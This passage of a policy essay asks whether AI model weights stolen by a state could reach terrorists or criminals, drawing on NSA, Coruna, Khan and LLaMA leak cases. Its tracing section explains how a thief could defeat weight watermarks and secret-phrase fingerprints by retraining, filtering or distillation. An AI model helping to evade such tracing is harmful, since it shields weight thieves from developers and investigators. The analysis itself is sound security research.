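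Investigators might never even learn that the transfer had happened. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and everyone knows that a terrorist group could not have made the uranium. A ransomware attack looks much the same whether the criminals used a stolen model, a freely downloadable one or their own skill. A pathogen released by terrorists would carry no mark of the model they had used to help make it. Investigators would probably try very hard to find the group, and the 97% gives some reason to think they would succeed, but they would then need to seize its computers to learn that it had used a model. Most harmful hacking with a stolen model would kill nobody, and would be investigated far less than a massacre.

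The punishment is just as uncertain. Robert Litwak's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) describes how, after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Bush administration promised to hold "fully accountable" any state that helped terrorists get or use weapons of mass destruction. The Obama administration repeated the promise word for word in 2010. It covers "providing expertise", which could reasonably include a model that guides people through making a biological weapon. So a state that gave such a model to terrorists might already risk the response that American presidents have threatened for nuclear transfers. But "fully accountable" is deliberately vague, and a war would be much harder to justify over a file that might have contributed to an attack than over a bomb that certainly did. For a model used in extortion or espionage, the likely penalty is more sanctions, and the governments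 most likely to sponsor armed groups have usually adapted to them.

A sponsor could also deny responsibility more convincingly for transferring model weights than for transferring a nuclear weapon. Another reader of Lieber and Press's summary suggested that a state with semi-independent security services, such as Pakistan or Iran, might blame a nuclear transfer on a small rogue faction. Press predicted that Iran's Supreme Leader would have any official who proposed this plan hanged. That is persuasive for a bomb, because no government would stake its survival on the mercy of an enemy that had just lost a city. With weights, the excuse would often be plausible, since one officer with a storage drive could have handed them over, and the accused government would risk much less if nobody believed it.

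The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly reassuring. It holds best for the abilities that worry people most, such as helping to make biological weapons. A government that expects a biological attack to lead to its own ruin has a strong reason to keep a model that teaches these weapons away from its allies, and a contagious disease could also spread back across its border. A model used for hacking, propaganda or drone software is more like the missiles that Iran has given to allied groups for years.

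A state can give Hezbollah rockets and keep its nerve agent locked up. But the same model file may both write code and contain knowledge of virology, and the state cannot hand over one ability without the other. It could try to train the dangerous knowledge out first, or give away a smaller model made for one purpose. Either would take work, and a cautious sponsor would want to be sure it had succeeded.

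### Lending the model

A state that has stolen a model can avoid much of this trouble by running it on its own computers and giving the group remote access, as AI companies do with their customers. Or, instead of giving the group direct access, its officers could take requests and pass back finished code or translated documents.

Nothing comparable exists for a nuclear bomb. The nearest equivalent among conventional weapons is sending advisers along with the missiles, as Iran did in July 2026, so that the sponsor keeps some of the skill to itself.

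| | Missiles | A copy of the weights | Access to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the sponsor take it back? | No, though it can stop sending more | No | Yes, immediately |
| Can the group pass it on? | Yes, but then it has fewer | Yes, and it keeps its own copy | Only by sharing its account or the answers it has saved |
| What does the sponsor learn about its use? | Whatever the group or the news reports | Whatever the group chooses to tell | Every request and every answer |
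| What might lead investigators to the sponsor? | Parts, markings and shipping routes | Hardware, payments, informants | Network traffic, accounts, informants |

Lending access to the model is usually better for the sponsor than giving away its weights. The sponsor keeps its leverage over the group and can read the group's plans as they develop. Iran's dealings with its allies suggest that a sponsor would value both. The group also benefits because it doesn't need to buy or hide expensive machines and can switch to a better model when the sponsor gets one. If the group misuses the model, the sponsor can cut off its access, as Anthropic did with the contractors who misused its models.

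Lending has drawbacks. Each request passes between the group and the sponsor, and a foreign intelligence service might intercept it. A government that reads each request will also find it harder to claim later that it knew nothing. Some groups might prefer a weaker model on their own machines to a stronger one whose owner reads everything they type. A group could also use distillation to copy some of the stolen model's abilities without the sponsor's consent.

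A state would therefore be most tempted to give away the weights themselves when remote access might fail. An ally under siege with its internet cut can't use a server abroad, and a government that expected to fall might want its allies to carry on without it. The recipient would probably be something like Hezbollah, which has a long record of loyalty and discipline, because a more loosely organised group would be more likely to lose the copy. These circumstances are rare, but they overlap with the emergency in which Byman expects states to abandon caution.

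Lending also creates a problem for the containment assumption, because terrorists and criminals can get help from a stolen model even if the weights never leave the state that stole them. The sponsor's self-interest offers some protection, since a state that refuses to hand out nerve agent would presumably also refuse to let an ally ask the model about it. But the state would have to enforce that refusal with its own filters, on a model whose safeguards it may have stripped out for its own convenience. Well-funded developers still struggle to stop determined users from getting round their filters, and an intelligence service running a stolen model may not try as hard.

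### Tracing a copy that gets out

Before giving away weights, a sponsor would want to know whether anyone could trace them. A developer can recognise its own model in broadly three ways.

The most direct way to identify a stolen model is to put a mark in its weights. During training, the developer slightly adjusts some of the weights so that a secret calculation on them yields a signature. The change is too small to noticeably affect the model's answers. The developer needs the model file to check for the mark. With the file, it can often identify the model even without a mark by comparing the weights with its own, because light retraining leaves most of them nearly unchanged.

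The second method also works when the developer can only send the model questions. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a special way to a secret phrase. The developer can then type the phrase into a suspect service and see whether the response appears. Several phrases are better than one. Suppose a developer plants 20, each with an odd reply that an unrelated model would give by chance once in a thousand tries. If a thief's retraining wiped out 17 of them, the remaining three would still be very strong evidence, because an unrelated model would match three or more only about once in a million times.

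The third method needs no preparation. Investigators ask both models many questions and compare the answers, including unusual mistakes and turns of phrase. The comparison is much more precise if the suspect service reveals the probability its model assigns to each possible next word. But distillation also passes on some of a model's habits, so a close match doesn't prove that anybody stole the weights.

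How reliable these methods are depends on how much the holder of the copy knows and how hard it tries to hide its origin. If a careless criminal posted the original file, the developer could easily identify it. An intelligence service could retrain the model heavily, block strange phrases before they reach it, or use it to train a new model and distribute only that. The new model would have none of the original numbers and would probably not react to the secret phrases, because nobody would have used them in its training. A thief that had also stolen the developer's training code might find the phrases and remove them. It could also train them into an unrelated model to mislead investigators.

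All three methods require the developer to have either the model file or a way to send the model prompts, and an armed group running its copy in private gives the developer neither. Tracing is therefore much more useful against someone who publishes a model or sells access to it than against a gang that uses it quietly.

The developer can also learn only that the model is its own from a match, because every copy made from the stolen file carries the same marks, whoever holds it. A developer could put a slightly different mark on the copy in each of its data centres to find out where the theft took place, but this wouldn't identify the thief or anyone who received the file later. The state that stole the model could mark the copies it issues to its own agencies, which might help it find a leaker, but it would be unlikely to share what it found with the developer.

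To learn who passed a copy on, investigators would have to rely on intercepted messages, informants, payments and tips from allies, which Lieber and Press thought mattered most anyway. Those methods could work, particularly if the group was careless or had only one plausible patron, but nobody has counted how often they succeed with stolen files. The 97% figure comes from attacks that killed at least ten people, so it is not a reliable estimate of a government's chance of getting caught if it gives model weights to a militia.

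### Publishing the weights

A state that stole a model could also publish the weights online. Terrorists and criminals could then download them without any relationship with the state, and so could companies, hobbyists and every other government.

Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish a frontier model it stole from the United States, because the developer could easily establish that the model was its own, and exposure of the theft would damage the state's diplomatic relations. The point about the developer is convincing, since tracing works best when a model is published. But although a secret phrase would prove that somebody had stolen the model, the state could post the model under the name of an invented hacker, and Banerjee himself says that activists might release a model for ideological reasons. The diplomatic damage therefore depends on whether the victim's government can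 identify the thief and is willing to do so publicly.

The better reason to expect restraint is that a state would lose most of what it gained from the theft by publishing the model. According to Banerjee, a stolen model is most valuable while it is not yet public and can speed up the thief's own AI research. Publishing it would give every rival the same boost. It would also reveal the break-in to the developer, and the thief could then lose its means of getting back in. A state that wanted money could instead try to sell the model privately to other governments. Banerjee suggests a price of $100 million or more, but doubts the model would be worth that much if free models were only a few months behind.

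The most plausible motive for a state to give away a stolen model is sabotage. A country whose AI companies are losing to American ones might want to publish the Americans' best model. Customers in places where American courts have little reach could then run it for the cost of the computing. It is unclear how much this would hurt the developer. The developer could respond by releasing a better model, as Banerjee expects it would if a thief tried to sell access to a stolen one, and respectable companies would hesitate to build on stolen property. Publication would do the most damage if the developer's lead rested on a single unreleased model, but the thief would also have the most reason to keep such a model for itself.

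That conflict is weaker for a state with little computing power, because it can't make much use of the model anyway. If it is already under heavy sanctions, it also has less to lose diplomatically. North Korea fits parts of this description, though its reputation suggests it would look for a buyer first. Litwak quotes the former US defence secretary Robert Gates as saying that North Korea would "sell anything they have to anybody who has the cash to buy it". China doesn't fit well, because it has the computers to exploit a stolen model and a lot of trade to protect. It could also hurt American developers' sales legally, and with less risk, by encouraging its own companies to publish good models.

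War could change these calculations for any of these states. Giving chemical weapons to an ally takes people, vehicles and a route that an enemy may be watching, but a government facing defeat could publish a model in hours from anywhere with a fast connection. It might also find the threat of publishing useful long before it faced defeat. Byman describes Iranian agents studying American embassies as possible targets so that Iran would have a response ready if the United States increased its pressure. A stolen model ready for release could serve the same purpose, though the state would have to keep a copy where its enemies couldn't destroy it for the threat to be believable.

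## Could a stolen model leak from the state that took it?

A state that intends to keep a stolen model to itself may still lose it. Outsiders could break into wherever it is stored, or an official could copy it to a poorly protected computer and forget about it. No frontier model is publicly known to have leaked this way from a state that stole it, but intelligence agencies have lost other files they badly wanted to keep to themselves. The closest precedent is the loss of a collection of hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications.

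### How the NSA lost its tools

One of the NSA's tools, EternalBlue, used a zero-day in Microsoft Windows to take over other computers on a network. The agency kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for several years because a fix would have made the tool useless.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's tools and tried to auction others. The auction failed (Fortune, 2017), but the group kept releasing files, including EternalBlue in a large release on 14 April 2017 (CERT-EU, 2019). Microsoft had issued a fix the month before, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

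The WannaCry attack began on 12 May, four weeks after that release. The WannaCry program used EternalBlue to spread by itself from computer to computer, locking files and demanding a ransom. It disabled hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In December the White House (2017) blamed North Korea, as did five other governments, including Britain's and Japan's. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, wrote that the attack had "cost billions", according to Reuters' *White House Says North Korea Is 'Directly Responsible' for the WannaCry Cyber Attack* (2017). The higher estimates reach about $4 billion.

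NotPetya followed on 27 June, ten and a half weeks after the release. It also used EternalBlue and displayed a ransom note, but it actually destroyed data. RAND cites an estimated total cost of more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, although the security firm ESET put 80% of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and said the Russian military had launched it.

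Governments attributed both of these attacks to states, though people often cite them as proof that a leaked state weapon ends up with criminals. The attacks are better evidence of how quickly other governments will use a leaked tool. North Korea took at most four weeks to do so, and Russia at most eleven.

Criminals also used EternalBlue, some of them before North Korea did. The security firm Proofpoint found that by early May 2017, before WannaCry, a gang was using it to install Adylkuzz, a program that secretly makes other people's computers generate cryptocurrency. Within a few weeks of the April release, intruders had put DoublePulsar, another NSA tool from the same collection, on more than 200,000 computers. Later in 2017 criminals added EternalBlue to software that steals bank logins.

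No single criminal attack with EternalBlue is known to have done anything like NotPetya's damage, probably more because of criminals' motives than their abilities. The Adylkuzz gang made money only while its victims' machines kept running, and an extortionist needs victims who believe that paying will help. Bossert pointed out that WannaCry's victims stopped paying once they heard that it didn't unlock anything. A terrorist group with the same tool would have had no reason to limit the damage.

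### Who were the Shadow Brokers?

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. A common guess was that the thieves had found them on a server outside the NSA's own network, as the security expert Bruce Schneier recalled in *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools* (2017). If so, the tools leaked from the kind of extra, less secure copy that RAND warns about.

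Schneier had argued in August 2016 that somebody stole the files in 2013 and kept them secret for three years. He thought only Russia or China was likely to do this, and he would have bet on Russia. In his view, Russia published the tools to warn the Obama administration against imposing sanctions over the hacking of the Democratic National Committee. By May 2017 he was less sure about the motive, noting in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (Schneier, 2017) that such tools are "much more valuable if kept secret", since Russia could have used them to detect NSA spying at home and to attack other countries.

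If Schneier's first guess was right, a state kept the stolen hacking tools secure for three years and then deliberately published them. If it was wrong, some other group had them all that time, and the NSA either didn't know or couldn't stop it. Both possibilities count against the containment assumption. A state that published the files would also have hurt itself, because WannaCry did a lot of damage in Russia and China. Bossert explained that the attack hit hardest where computers were poorly defended, whatever the attacker had intended.

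A leaked model would be harder to deal with than a leaked hacking tool in one respect, because no update can make it stop working. Microsoft's fix stopped EternalBlue from working on every computer where it was installed, although many people were slow to install it. A leaked model would lose value only as better models appear and as defenders fix the software flaws it could find, and its knowledge of pathogens might stay dangerous for many years. However, a frontier model needs expensive hardware, whereas anyone with a laptop could use EternalBlue.

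### Copies that other states got first

At least two Chinese groups had NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec's 2019 report *Buckeye* describes an espionage group that used a version of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers released that tool. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec doesn't name countries in such reports, but others link the group to China. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News it was "the first time we've ever seen this happen", and was surprised that nobody had noticed for two years.

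In a second, older case, the Israeli security company Check Point found that APT31, a group affiliated with China, had copied an NSA hacking tool called EpMe in 2014 (Itkin and Cohen, *The Story of Jian*, 2021). The group used its version from at least 2015 until March 2017, when Microsoft fixed the flaw that the tool exploited. The American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had reported the flaw to Microsoft, so the group may well have been using the tool against an American target.

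Symantec and Check Point do not know how the Chinese groups got the tools, but both suspect that the groups captured them while the NSA was using them. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt its version from traces in recorded network traffic, and considers a badly secured NSA server or a rogue insider less likely. Check Point suggests three possibilities for Jian: the NSA attacked a Chinese target, it attacked another target that the Chinese group was also watching, or the group broke into the NSA's own systems.

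The two cases are less alarming for model weights than they first appear, because a hacking tool has to run on the victim's computer, and every use gives the victim a chance to capture it. A model's weights stay on the machine that runs them. A state could use a stolen model to write attack software for years, and its victims could capture only that software. Of the ways the NSA's tools could have leaked, only a break-in or an insider could leak a model in the same way.

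The Chinese groups also seem to have kept what they took. APT31 used its copy for at least two years, and no criminal group is known to have obtained it from APT31. The evidence on Buckeye is less clear. The group disappeared in mid-2017, and the United States indicted three alleged members that November, but someone kept using its NSA-derived tools until at least September 2018. Symantec suggests that Buckeye may have passed some of them to an associated group, or that it stayed active longer than people had thought. If it did pass them on, the new users still appeared to be seeking information rather than money.

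### An iPhone kit that reached criminals

A recent case comes much closer to showing a tool pass all the way from states to criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a professionally written kit for breaking into iPhones through three sets of users in 2025. In February, Google caught a customer of a commercial surveillance company using part of it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the kit against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

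The phone security company iVerify called this the first observed mass attack on iPhones and saw similarities with earlier tools linked to the US government (The Hacker News, 2026). Two former employees of L3Harris, an American defence contractor, told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division had developed at least part of the kit (Schneier, *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, 2026). An employee of that division apparently sold it to the Russian government. A former manager of the division pleaded guilty to selling eight pieces of hacking software to a Russian broker (Uren, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, 2025).

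A tool that probably originated in America reached Russian spies and then Chinese thieves. Google could not work out how the kit changed hands, and it may never have leaked from the Russian state. A broker could have sold one copy to Russian intelligence and another to the criminals. Google suspects "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits", which would fit both explanations equally well.

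The criminals also got the kit late. The newest iPhone software it could break into dated from December 2023, so by the end of 2025 it worked only on phones that hadn't been updated in about two years. A spy agency with a stolen model might likewise give it up only once it had something better. If the model's main danger is hacking, that delay would help defenders a good deal. It would help less with biological weapons, because nobody can update the human body to fix its weaknesses.

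### Do likely thief states guard secrets badly?

China is the state that American officials and AI companies worry about most, and its record of protecting data is poor. In February 2026 an account calling itself FlamingChina offered to sell what it said were files from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. The samples included papers marked "secret" and drawings of bombs and missiles. The seller wanted thousands of dollars for a preview and hundreds of thousands for everything, according to *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, an April CNN article by Yee.

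The thief claimed to have removed more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) unnoticed over about six months. CNN could not verify this, but several experts who saw the samples thought they were genuine. At that average speed, the thief could have copied a two-terabyte model in under an hour. If the thief's account is true, the Tianjin centre either lacked a limit on outgoing data like the one Anthropic has, or wasn't monitoring that data.

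The target matters as much as the quantity, because a state might well run a stolen frontier model at a shared national computing centre. Few intelligence agencies would have enough specialised computers of their own. The Tianjin centre may not have suitable chips, and a state would presumably take more care with a stolen American model than with an ordinary client's files, but the clients' files at Tianjin included missile designs, which were also important.

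Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that China has had "really poor cybersecurity for a very long time" across many industries. A database that apparently held personal details of up to a billion Chinese citizens was open to anyone on the internet for more than a year, and it drew wide attention only in 2022, when somebody offered the data for sale. Cary also said that many of the governments interested in the Tianjin files might already have them. A stolen model could likewise pass from the state that took it to several others before any criminal saw it, and each of those states would also have to keep it secure.

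Hacking contractors are another weak point. In February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that broke into foreign networks for Chinese police and intelligence. The files included contracts, sales material and employees' chat logs. American prosecutors later said that i-Soon had dealt with at least 43 offices of the police and the Ministry of State Security. Selling to that many offices gives a company many opportunities to lose files.

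Russia has had a similar leak. In March 2023 a group of newspapers published the Vulkan files, thousands of pages from a Moscow contractor that built hacking and disinformation systems for Russian military and domestic intelligence. The source was angry about the invasion of Ukraine. Neither leak is fully comparable to the loss of a model, because many people handle documents and chat logs, which usually get less protection than an agency's most valuable files.

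A contractor may also give its customers access on purpose. In October 2026 the FBI described a portal through which third parties could read stolen emails. The hackers who ran it were linked to Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company, and had stolen email in Southeast Asia, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access to Stolen Emails* (2026). A contractor could run a similar portal for a stolen model. Customers could use the model without getting its weights, but anyone who broke into the portal might get the weights too.

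Like Chinese and Russian agencies, American ones have failed to protect their secrets. The NSA and the CIA, two of the best-funded intelligence agencies in the world, both lost their hacking secrets within a year. WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers released the NSA's EternalBlue exploit. Criminals get into American agencies as well. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* that the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed in September 2026 to have stolen data on FBI employees, some of whom worked on China, Russia or electronic surveillance. The CIA and the FBI were already suspected victims of a Chinese campaign when *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) added the Department of Agriculture to the list in December.

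Failures, such as the supercomputing centre's loss of its data, also get far more attention than successes, so we can't use a list of leaks to estimate what share of secrets escape. But the list does show that being worth billions of dollars and belonging to a powerful government are not enough to keep a secret safe.

### Why a spy agency's copy might be safer

A developer has to keep its best models running around the clock for millions of customers, which limits how well it can isolate the weights. RAND notes that commercial models need to be available online, and that this rules out some of the strongest protections. An intelligence agency doesn't have to serve customers, so it could store the weights in one guarded building on computers with no connection to the outside world, let in only a few dozen people, and search them on the way out.

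That is close to RAND's description of SL5. At that level, weights not serving customers are kept on a completely isolated network, under rules that would stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. RAND calls for the same protection as top-secret material, and thinks a company would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it. A state's own agencies already have that expertise. A model stolen from a company at or just below SL3 could therefore be better protected by the state that took it than by the company.

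Spy agencies keep many technical secrets for years. RAND cites its own 2017 study, which found that a median of five years passed between a zero-day's discovery by someone who built tools with it and its detection by an outsider. If a state kept a stolen model secret for that long, a copy that then leaked would be several generations behind the newest models, and freely downloadable models might have overtaken it.

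The state also has an incentive to prevent a leak, which would harm it as much as publishing the model would. It can threaten a careless official with prison or worse, which no American company can do to its engineers.

An isolated copy of a stolen model isn't much use. A state can study it, ask it questions and have it write software that somebody then carries out of the room. But analysts at other agencies would have to travel to it, and the state's AI companies would get almost nothing from it. Hackers who wanted the model to break into foreign networks by itself would have to connect it to the internet or build a one-way route for its instructions. The more the state hoped to gain from the theft, the more pressure it would face to relax the model's isolation.

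### How the risk grows with each copy

We can estimate roughly how this pressure adds up. Suppose that each site with a copy has a chance *r* of losing it in any one year, and that one site's losses don't make another's more or less likely. The chance that at least one of *n* sites has lost the model after *t* years is then:

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*n* × *t*)

The table uses 1% for *r*. Nobody knows the true figure, and I chose this one only because it makes the pattern easy to see.

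| Sites with a copy | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22% |
| 20 | 18% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

In practice, some sites would be safer than others. An agency would probably keep the first copy in its best facility and send later ones to places with less experience of guarding secrets. If the headquarters had a 0.5% chance of a leak each year and nine contractors had a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 37%. Perfect security at headquarters would barely lower it.

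The assumption of independence makes the table somewhat too pessimistic. Sites in one country often use the same software and face the same attackers, so a single flaw might expose ten of them at once, with no further failures for years. For a given risk at each site, this clustering lowers the chance that at least one will fail. It doesn't help much with a model, though, because one failure is enough to leak it and nobody can recover the copy.

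A state that stole a model might make many copies because several groups could want one. The armed forces might want one for planning or for drones, perhaps on field equipment that an enemy could capture. Regional security bureaus might want their own, and the contractors who write hacking tools would ask for one too. An ally might receive a copy in return for intelligence or oil. Each recipient would have backups, technicians and suppliers, so the state would know less and less about who had access to the model.

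### What happened when companies shared their weights

Two AI companies have had a model leak after outsiders received its weights. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted them on the online forum 4chan, and anyone could download them.

In January 2024, an unfamiliar model appeared on a public website, and users noticed that it was unusually good. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was one of the company's models, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. He called it an old model that the company had distributed quite openly. The file carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral recognise the model but did not help the company recover it.

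These are the only well-documented leaks of leading models' weights, and both came from people who had received a copy legitimately. A state's stolen copies probably wouldn't leak within a week as LLaMA did, because Meta was sharing with academics who had little to fear and mostly believed in open research, while a Chinese military contractor who leaked a model would face a long prison sentence. Still, the state would be relying, as Meta did, on everyone with the file obeying the rules.

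A careful state could avoid much of this risk by running the model in one or two data centres and giving its agencies and allies remote access. It could then add users without making more copies, though it would lose the protection of keeping the model in a building with no outside connections. A government interested mainly in espionage might well choose this arrangement.

It works less well for a government that stole the model to help its own AI companies catch up. The companies' engineers could learn something by sending the model questions, as they can already do with the public versions of American models. But they would need the weights to examine the model's inner workings, retrain it or build their own products on it.

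## Could officials, contractors or hackers inside the thief state sell the model?

A thief state that keeps outsiders away from its copy can still lose it to one of its own employees or contractors. The analysts, engineers and contractors who work with a stolen model would know that another government or a rich gang might pay for it. No one is publicly known to have sold a model that a state had stolen. But people have sold, leaked or privately used other secrets held by states, including nuclear designs that one country had taken from others.

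### A. Q. Khan

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch firm that did research for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium. Urenco makes centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium for power stations and can also enrich it for bombs. Khan helped translate German documents about one of the most advanced designs. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he offered his services to Pakistan's government, and in December 1975 he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts.

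Pakistan was the thief state, and Khan ran the laboratory that used the stolen designs to enrich uranium for its weapons. From 1987 he and a group of foreign businessmen sold the same technology to other countries. Iran bought first, reportedly for about $3 million. North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, who was then Pakistan's president. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges and received plans for a bomb. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

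The Khan case is the closest known parallel to an insider reselling a stolen model, but it has two weaknesses. First, all the known customers were governments, so the case is evidence that stolen technology can spread from one state to several others, but not that it reaches terrorists. Second, people still dispute how much Pakistan's government knew. Khan said in his confession that he had acted without authority, but later said that the army had known about shipments to North Korea. He also released a letter, apparently from a North Korean official, about payments to senior Pakistani officers, who called it a fabrication. If the generals approved the sales, Khan was acting more as an agent of the government than as a rogue insider.

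By the end, Khan's network was also passing on designs as computer files. Investigators found plans for a compact warhead on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family who supplied Khan. The Swiss government destroyed the files it had seized, but nobody knew how many other copies existed. A stolen model would consist of computer files from the start, so it would be just as hard to know how many copies there were.

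Two other Pakistani nuclear scientists did approach a terrorist group. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, formerly a senior figure at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, and his colleague Abdul Majeed met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in August 2001 and discussed nuclear weapons. They seem to have acted out of religious sympathy rather than for money. As far as outsiders know, al-Qaeda gained very little, because it had no uranium and no facility to enrich it. Still, the meeting shows that someone with state secrets may seek out terrorists even when a government would pay more.

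### Peter Williams

The best-documented recent sale of hacking tools was by Peter Williams, an Australian who became general manager of Trenchant, the hacking division of L3Harris. Trenchant writes exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a device. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026), Williams admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. The company sold such software only to the American government and selected allies.

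Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which draws on the court's Statement of Offense, Williams got around this by copying files onto a portable hard drive at the Washington and Sydney offices. He then moved them to his own computer, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent them to the buyer. He signed a separate contract for each item under the name John Taylor. The first was worth about $240,000 and a later one $2 million. Together the contracts promised him more than $4 million, of which he collected about $1.3 million.

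Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* (2026) recounts the different motives the two sides gave the court. Williams and his family described depression, burnout and the strain of being the only earner. Prosecutors pointed out that Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025. They said he wanted a more luxurious life and chose the Russian buyer simply because it paid the most. His lawyer said he had sold only the tools he thought "least likely to create harm".

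On either account, a very good salary didn't stop him. The thief state's contractors may be more tempted. Employees of i-Soon, the Chinese hacking contractor whose files leaked in 2024, complained in chats about their low pay.

Williams began selling in April 2022. In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code, and the company put Williams in charge of the internal investigation. Trenchant then dismissed one of his subordinates. Williams sold another item in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. He confessed in August, when they confronted him with his contracts and payment records. He had unrestricted access to the secure network, including its logs, so he was well placed to know what the company could detect.

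It is less clear where the tools went. Prosecutors called the buyer "Company 3" in court, but the details they read out pointed to Operation Zero, which openly advertises that it buys zero-days, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* (2026). When the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, it said the firm had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to MeriTalk. Williams kept selling to the Russians even after he noticed a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold to them. Zero Day suggests that criminals may have been among the later buyers, but the published court documents don't name any. Prosecutors also haven't said publicly what the eight items could be used to break into.

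Williams chose a broker for its prices and had no control over which customers ended up with his employer's tools. An official who sold a stolen model through a middleman would also have no control over who got it, even if they hoped that only a government would.

### Coruna

Coruna, the iPhone hacking kit that suspected Russian spies and then Chinese thieves used in 2025, may include some of what Williams sold. The former L3Harris employees' account and the resemblance to American tools that iVerify noticed both support this. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found long explanatory comments by native English speakers in the kit, and the newest iPhone software the kit could attack came out in the middle of Williams's sales.

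None of this proves the connection. Resemblance is weak evidence of authorship, because exploit developers move between companies and learn from each other's work. Even if Trenchant wrote part of Coruna, another insider or one of the company's government customers could have lost it.

The suspected Russian spies hid the Coruna kit on Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. The thieves used it against any iPhone that visited their fake financial sites, wherever it was. They installed software that searched notes for phrases such as "bank account" and took information from 18 cryptocurrency apps. They also carelessly put a test version of the kit online with its internal names visible, which is how Google learned that it was called Coruna. The thieves probably could not have written the kit's 23 iPhone exploits themselves.

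Other criminals have since used Coruna on a larger scale. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that bought online advertisements leading to pages that infect out-of-date iPhones, using exploits from Coruna and a second kit, DarkSword. Between May and November 2026, Roshan and Stein linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation and found that it was targeting people in more than 47 countries.

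iVerify found about one spyware infection for every 1,000 phones that consumers checked with its free scanner, and about three-quarters of its detections involved criminals using one of those two kits, according to Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*. The people who run such a scan may be unusually worried about their phones, and careful spies are harder to detect than thieves, so these figures don't tell us how common each kind of attack is overall. They do suggest that tools of this quality have become an ordinary part of criminal business.

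### A spy's toolkit in a ransomware attack

An insider can also profit from a state's tools without selling them. Symantec's *China-linked Espionage Tools Used in Ransomware Attacks* (2025) describes a set of hacking tools that an attacker used from July 2024 against foreign ministries and other government bodies in southeastern Europe and Southeast Asia. The set included a version of PlugX, a program for secretly controlling other people's computers. Symantec had seen it used only by spies linked to China.

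In late November 2024, somebody used the same tools against a medium-sized software company in South Asia, stole its data, locked its computers and demanded $2 million, or $1 million if the company paid within three days.

The tools themselves establish that much, but Symantec had to guess why a spy would do this. It concluded that the most likely explanation was an employee, possibly acting alone, making money on the side with the employer's toolkit. Symantec thought it less likely that the ransom demand was a cover for espionage, because the demand hid the spying tools badly, the company was of no obvious strategic interest, and the attacker seemed to have spent time trying to get the money.

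Symantec also noted that the attack had links to Bronze Starlight, a group based in China that other researchers had connected to several kinds of ransomware. This is hard to reconcile with Symantec's view that Chinese espionage groups, unlike North Korean ones, had no history of extortion for profit. In 2020, American prosecutors charged members of APT41, another Chinese hacking group, with both espionage and crimes for profit, including ransomware attacks. Such cases make it more plausible that Chinese hackers moonlight, but also harder to rule out that the employer knew about this attack and took a share. If it did, the case would be closer to Russia's official tolerance of Evil Corp.

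Insiders would find it easier to use the model for their own crimes than to sell it. An operator with a login could ask the model to find flaws in a company's network or write attack software, then use the results at home. The operator would not have to smuggle out a large file or trust a buyer to keep quiet, and the requests might look much like official work. Keeping the weights in one well-guarded data centre would not prevent this if agencies had remote access. The risk depends on how many people have accounts and how carefully the state checks the logs.

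### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's tools

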